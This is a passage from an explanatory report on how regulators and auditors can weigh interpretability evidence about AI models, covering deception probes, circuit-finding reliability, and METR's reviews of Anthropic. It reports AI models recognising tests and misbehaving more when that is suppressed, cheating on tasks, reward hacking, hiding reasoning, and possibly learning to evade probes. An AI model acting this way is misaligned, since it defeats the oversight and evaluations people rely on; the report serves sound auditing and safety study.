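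Later work at Anthropic helps separate the value of reading activations from the value of seeing the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to turn activations into a written description and another to turn the description back into activations. They gave this tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned AI model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to that model's training data.

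Barez and colleagues had a less encouraging result with a similar kind of tool, finding that agents that could read activations were no better at predicting how an AI model would behave in changed circumstances than agents that read only transcripts. The two results may both be right, because finding a planted objective is a different task from predicting everyday behaviour.

### Signs that an AI model recognises a test

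Interpretability has helped researchers study how an AI model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal directions associated with such remarks, suppressed those directions and repeated some of the tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of the repeated tests, which suggests that its good results had partly depended on recognising the test.

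Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this work was one of the cases that influenced his thinking. Fairly simple steering did better in this work than more complicated methods.

The experiment supports the second claim in the table, that changing a feature changes the behaviour. That is enough to cast doubt on a set of test results, even without a full account of how Sonnet recognises tests. But steering can also disturb an AI model in ways unrelated to test awareness. An inspector should ask for a comparison with steering by the same amount in random directions before treating extra misbehaviour as a sign of what the model would do in ordinary use.

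An AI model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where their tool's descriptions referred to a test but Claude's own text did not. They confirmed these findings by other methods. Such checks are needed because the tool's training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true.

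### When most alarms are false

A probe that looks excellent in the laboratory can be wrong most of the time in use. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose a probe catches 95% in ordinary use, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 999. The share of alarms that are correct is

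95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

The same probe gives very different results when deception is more or less common:

| Share of answers that are deceptive | Correct alarms per 100,000 answers | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

A developer that tests its probe on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers will get the results in the top row, but its customers may get those in one of the bottom two rows.

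The probe is still useful for triage. A reviewer who read the 1,094 flagged answers, about 1% of the total, would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a company that blocked every flagged answer would block more than ten honest answers for each deceptive one.

Counting alarms is a poor way to tell whether an AI model is at all deceptive. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, a completely honest model would set off 1,100 alarms, slightly more than the deceptive model does. An inspector would learn more by reading a sample of the flagged answers.

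With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the probe's alarms would be correct, but the probe would usually miss more deception. If it had a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and still caught 95% of deceptive answers, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. To show that the false-alarm rate is that low, the developer would need to test about 30,000 honest answers without a single false alarm.

All these figures apply only if the AI model hasn't adapted to the probe. If a developer penalises the model during training whenever the probe flags deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to represent deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Before accepting a probe as a test, an inspector should therefore ask whether the developer used it in training.

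### From explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was now concentrating on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text were making progress. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

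Interpretability research is urgent partly because developers now catch many problems by reading AI models' written reasoning, and this may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to explain the incidents in which its AI models hacked real websites, and interpretability research may provide important evidence by showing what a model was representing when it acted.

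Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which they can measure progress. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

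Other researchers still think regulators will need what the field originally promised. Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, but they argue that nobody can fully establish an AI model's aims without looking inside it. Barez and colleagues recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several, and warn that a partial analysis can create false confidence.

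Companies that sell the tools are more optimistic. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an AI model cheats to get a high score, and probes that use the signal to detect the cheating in real time. "Accompanies" is the weakest claim in the table, but it is enough for an alarm if the false-alarm rate is low in ordinary use and there is evidence that the signal persists as AI models change. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

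## How auditors weigh claims about a model's internals

A regulator who receives a mechanistic claim has to judge something she can't see directly. Financial auditors do this every year, because company accounts contain many estimates. For example, a manufacturer that sells washing machines with a two-year guarantee has to estimate the cost of repairs that customers haven't asked for yet.

The international standard for auditing such estimates, ISA 540, allows auditors to use one or more of three approaches. They can examine how the company made the estimate, including its method, data and assumptions. They can make their own estimate and compare it with the company's. Or they can look at what happened between the end of the financial year and the date of their report.

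Suppose the manufacturer sold 100,000 machines, expects 4% to break down and pays £50 for each repair, so it sets aside £200,000. The auditor thinks the evidence supports a failure rate of 5% to 7%, which would cost £250,000 to £350,000. By her estimate, the company has set aside at least £50,000 too little. A rush of repairs in the first weeks of the new year would support her estimate. She also compares last year's estimate with what the repairs eventually cost, since a company that always errs in its own favour may be biased.

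An auditor can try the same approaches on a claim that a circuit causes a behaviour, or on an absence claim:

| Approach | "This circuit causes the behaviour" | "The model has no hidden goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the method | Possible with the developer's code, data and settings | Possible, but shows only where the developer looked |
| Make an independent estimate | Possible with the model's weights | She can repeat the search, but can't make it exhaustive |
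| Compare with later events | She can disable the circuit and test new inputs straight away | Trouble-free use is weak support, while one clear counterexample refutes the claim |

The independent estimate is useful only if competent analysts studying the same model tend to reach the same answer. There is now some evidence on whether they do so for circuits.

### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

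Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a circuit finding depends on the choices of the person looking for it. Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, and a task that interpretability researchers often use to try out their methods. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

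An analyst searching for the circuit has to decide how to rank the connections, what to put in place of the ones she disables, how to measure the effect, and how well a circuit must score before it counts. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and committed to an analysis plan before running it. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 each produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit scored well enough.

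A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the early, middle or late layers contributed most, and whether the circuit was small, medium or spread widely through the network. A company might file a statement like this to describe a high-risk system's general logic under the EU AI Act.

The most common statement, found in 41.1% of the results, was that the behaviour came from a widely spread circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it came from a small circuit mainly in the late layers. These statements contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task. The statements differed in 73.2% of all possible pairs of results, a figure Mahale calls the *flip rate*.

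A flip rate can be high even when most analysts agree. Suppose six out of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers". Ten people make 45 pairs, and 6 × 4 = 24 of those pairs disagree, so the flip rate is

24 ÷ 45 ≈ 53%

Mahale's results included nine different statements. If all nine had been equally common, the flip rate would have been about 89%, so the actual rate of 73% is closer to an even spread than to agreement.

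The median pair of circuits behind the statements also shared only 4% of its connections. When Mahale checked which sentences each circuit completed correctly, two circuits agreed barely more often than chance would predict from their overall accuracy. The low overlap therefore isn't explained by different circuits doing the same job, which Méloux and colleagues found can happen in their toy networks.

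Making the analyses more alike reduced the disagreement but did not remove it:

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All results | 73% |
| Both analysts measure the effect in the same way | 59% |
| The statement leaves out the circuit's size | 57% |
| The statement leaves out size, and both circuits are the same size | 27% |

Fixing any one of the other choices lowered the flip rate by at most about three percentage points. The random seed, which determined the example sentences, made almost no difference.

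The methods do find something real. Mahale also drew random circuits and turned them into statements in the same way. Among circuits of the same size, the full statements disagreed for 27% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42% of pairs of random ones. An inspector could therefore treat a circuit as a lead, but couldn't assume that another competent analyst would report the same one.

The 73% figure may overstate how often two researchers would disagree in practice. It gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas analysts learn from the same tutorials and tend to use the same few combinations. The results were also skewed toward one of the four ways of measuring the effect, which rejected almost no circuits and so supplied 52% of the results rather than a quarter. But if analysts agree only because they have the same habits, their agreement is little evidence about the model.

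Mahale stresses that the study covers one model and one task, and that nobody has tested whether the result holds for larger models. A repeat on a second small model was planned but not yet run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### A rule for filing

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a company may file a circuit-based statement. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each. It runs all the combinations and reports what share of the results gives the most common statement. It may file that statement if

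share of results that agree ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the results have to agree. The ten analysts who split six to four would fail. If they had split eight to two they would pass, even though 36% of pairs would still disagree. The GPT-2 statement, at 41%, fails by a wide margin. So does a much vaguer version meant for members of the public, which allowed only two possible answers and reached 73%.

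The rule is attractive because a regulator only has to determine how much depends on the settings, not which settings are correct.

But a company could pass by filing something too vague to be useful. The network in Mahale's study had about 32,000 connections, and every circuit with 5,000 or more of them produced the same statement. Random circuits of that size did too, because a circuit that large touches nearly every part of the network. A regulator should therefore ask for the same figure for random circuits and give no credit for agreement that they also produce. The regulator should also have someone other than the company write the list of settings, since a shorter list makes agreement easier.

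A claim about a model's internals could be wrong even if several methods support it, because the methods might share a flaw. The auditor would still need to disable the circuit it describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes on inputs she has chosen herself.

A strict rule could also discourage suppliers from offering circuits as evidence if architecture diagrams don't have to pass an equally hard test. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to submit circuits, and a supplier can instead describe a system's general logic by giving its architecture, data and training goal.

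### What Anthropic claimed and what METR checked

Anthropic used interpretability evidence as part of the safety argument in its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that its interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a wide range of contexts. It did not think the work was likely to catch misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, unless the researchers had studied those contexts.

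This claim is careful and states where it applies. But Anthropic gave no probability and no record of how often such investigations succeed. The closest thing to a record is a set of exercises in which its auditors examined AI models that Anthropic had deliberately made misbehave. In one, an automated audit caught seven of ten planted quirks. In another, a person working with an automated agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both normal ones. These exercises tested auditing methods more broadly, on weaker AI models, so they don't give a success rate for interpretability. METR had already warned in its 2025 review against reading too much into such trials, because the planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was unsurprising.

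METR reviewed a revised version of the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026 and gave separate verdicts on two claims. It agreed that Anthropic's assessment, including the interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous goals that the model pursued consistently. It answered "Uncertain" to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.

METR accepted a claim about what Anthropic saw. A regulator cares more about whether the model has a dangerous goal, and finding none is good evidence that none exists only if the assessment would probably have found one. METR doubted that it would have, partly because AI models may recognise artificial tests. METR also knew of several minor kinds of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, for example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its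 predecessor, although the two sets of tests weren't identical. Like the washing-machine auditor's independent estimate, these observations gave METR a separate check on the assessment.

METR engages much less with the interpretability evidence in its review. It lists nine points about these two claims, and Anthropic resolved two of those points in private. None of the nine discusses the person-weeks of interpretability work or mentions steering, although steering bears directly on METR's main complaint. Anthropic had run most of its important tests both with and without steering meant to stop the model from recognising that it was being tested. METR asked for more investigation of test recognition without saying what it thought of this attempt.

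METR listed only its disagreements, so a reader can't tell whether it was satisfied with the evidence, thought it unimportant, or thought it too hard to check. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its first review two weeks after starting, and says it worked from documents and answers to more than two dozen questions. That was enough to examine Anthropic's reasoning, but not to repeat several person-weeks of research on the model's activations.

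METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against common problems, but much weaker evidence against a goal that would rarely show in the model's behavior.

### How much an auditor can see

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues described the kinds of access an auditor might have. With *black-box* access, she can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access lets her read the weights and activations, change them and train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access gives her information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

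An auditor needs at least the relevant activations to run a probe, and she also needs to be able to change them to patch or steer a model. An auditor with only black-box access therefore can't test any of a developer's mechanistic claims, however many questions she asks the model.

Seth and Sankarapu turn these kinds of access into a scale and use it to define an *audit gap*. They estimate what level of access someone would need to check the evidence a law accepts, and compare it with the level that independent evaluators routinely get. Of the seven laws and policies they examine most closely, they rate California's SB 53 worst, because checking claims about catastrophic risk would require access that evaluators don't have. They rate Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, best because many of its claims break down into parts that an outsider can test.

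These ratings depend on what one thinks a law requires. SB 53 requires developers to provide plans and reports, not proof that a model has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply on paper, and ask only whether an outsider could check the underlying claim. They distinguish their idea from the "expectation gap" in financial auditing, which is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors can deliver. For SB 53 the two look much alike, because people could mistake a lawful filing for a guarantee that the model has no hidden goals.

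The ratings are also based on the access evaluators had in 2024 and 2025, and some evaluators now have more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company. The new access could narrow the gap considerably for one evaluator at one developer. But it depends on an agreement with Anthropic, and a regulator who relies on METR's findings would lose her evidence if the agreement ended.

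Access is also different from assurance, which depends on how far the auditor has to take the company's word. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to clarify this. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems, at the lowest level, to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic is an example of a lower level. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

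The question improved the report, but the correction came from Anthropic's search of its own records. METR also arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, which is a good way to catch false answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR found no substantial inconsistencies, though it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown. A review like this can catch honest mistakes but would be much less reliable against a company determined to mislead.

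### Redactions and the right to publish

An auditor who sees private evidence usually can't publish all of it. METR judges a company's redactions by how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons are accurate, whether it struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. The last of these is especially useful to a regulator because she can learn whether the conclusion depends on text she can't read.

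METR's reviews of Anthropic have differed a great deal on this point:

| Review | What readers could not see | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Small passages, mostly technical details of training | Some of it affected METR's view of the models' abilities |
| March 2026 | Five passages | Little influence on METR's conclusions |
| May 2026 | Internal tests and survey data that the report only summarised | METR did not judge whether leaving them out was appropriate |
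| November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Important to METR's conclusions |

METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates research. According to the review, Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic never published, including internal monitoring for signs of faster research. Readers could therefore check less of its argument than they could in the report METR reviewed in March, even though a count of redactions would have made this one look more open. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, a judgement readers would have struggled to reach without the underlying data.

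A company's right to block a review matters even if the company never uses it. If companies suppress the harshest reviews, the published ones will make the industry look safer than it is. In March 2026 METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review. Anthropic used its editing rights only to have METR reword one minor point. It had also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which protected against a silent veto because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

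METR said then that it wanted companies to give up the general veto and keep only the right to redact. Its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic describes terms closer to that. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR had more freedom to publish than in March, but the public could check less of its reasoning because so much of the best evidence was secret. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to rely on anyone's summary of it.

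Such heavy redaction is sometimes avoidable. METR said that the redactions in its report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Redaction is harder to avoid in a report on a single company's research speed, because the most informative evidence is often what competitors would most like to know.

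Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks most of what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is still too vague to verify or disprove, so investigators should focus on producing evidence rather than certifying claims. Publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator.

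Anthropic defends giving evaluators private access instead, arguing that some of the information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, and Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But private access leaves the public dependent on the evaluator's judgement. Giving a second evaluator the same evidence would restore some of the scrutiny lost to secrecy. If the two reached different conclusions, a regulator would learn that the evidence was less clear than either report suggested. Mahale's flip rate similarly shows how far a circuit depends on the analyst.

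### Can tests of behaviour support an absence claim?

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests good enough for many purposes, including measuring bias and showing that a model has some ability. They object to using these tests to show that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, because the model could conceal it during the tests. They call a safety claim *fragile*, though not necessarily false, if no independent party can check it under comparable conditions or if the evidence isn't of a kind that could support it.

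In its February report, Anthropic admits that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to rule out deception from them alone, and points out that neuroscience can't do this for people either. The report therefore combines evidence about what the model can do, how Anthropic trained it, how similar models have behaved, and how well Anthropic's auditing methods work.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden goal would pass a test half the time, then after a pass her suspicion should fall to

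(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

More tests may help a lot or not at all:

| Evidence | Chance that a model with a hidden goal passes everything | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 50% | 5.3% |
| Three tests that fail independently | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Three tests that always fail together | 50% | 5.3% |
| Any number of tests that the model can reliably defeat | 100% | 10% |

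Seth and Sankarapu's argument is decisive in the bottom row, where the tests can't distinguish the two kinds of model. Anthropic's argument depends on something like the row with three independent tests. A regulator has to decide which row is closer to the truth, and that depends on whether the model can hide its goals, which METR was uncertain about. Anthropic's case is reasonable for a model with limited abilities, but it gets weaker as models improve.

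Interpretability can add to behavioural tests if it fails for different reasons than they do. If a hidden goal is active while the model behaves well, the activations may show signs of it. But if the goal isn't active in any of the situations the auditors study, neither method will find it. Anthropic acknowledged this when it limited its claim to goals that are active in many contexts. Because both methods can miss the same goals, a regulator shouldn't count their results as fully independent evidence.

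Seth and Sankarapu propose limiting the weight laws give to behavioural evidence. They also propose expanding existing voluntary pre-release testing to include probes, activation patching and comparisons of models before and after training. A pilot would be worthwhile, mainly to show evaluators which results they can reproduce. Until then, a circuit reported in a safety file should come with a figure for how often other defensible settings give the same result.

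### Shared rules for checking a finding

Financial auditors work from common standards, but interpretability researchers have no equivalent. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called on the field to develop shared standards. They want an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time, including results too small for a paper. Checks that prove useful would gradually become written guidelines. Lan and colleagues also want a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if an experiment or assumption fails, people can see which claims are in doubt.

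An auditor could ask for evidence that a researcher has done some basic checks, even without being able to carry them out. The researcher should test a finding on random or complete sets of examples rather than hand-picked ones, and report the cases where it fails. She should also run the same method on a random network or with scrambled labels, since a method that finds a convincing explanation there can't be trusted elsewhere. For causal claims, she should intervene on the model instead of relying on correlations.

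Other sciences already have standards for reporting and rating evidence. Biologists agreed on the minimum information a study of gene activity must report so that others can interpret and repeat it, and medical researchers use a shared system called GRADE to rate the quality of evidence. Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

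Mahale's results suggest that such guidelines would have to be quite detailed. Agreeing on how to measure a circuit's effect was the most useful single convention in that study, but 59% of pairs still disagreed. If researchers standardised every setting, their reports would match but could all be wrong in the same way. A guideline would be more useful if it also required each finding to include a prediction, such as how much a behaviour should decrease when an auditor disables the circuit on inputs the developer hasn't seen.
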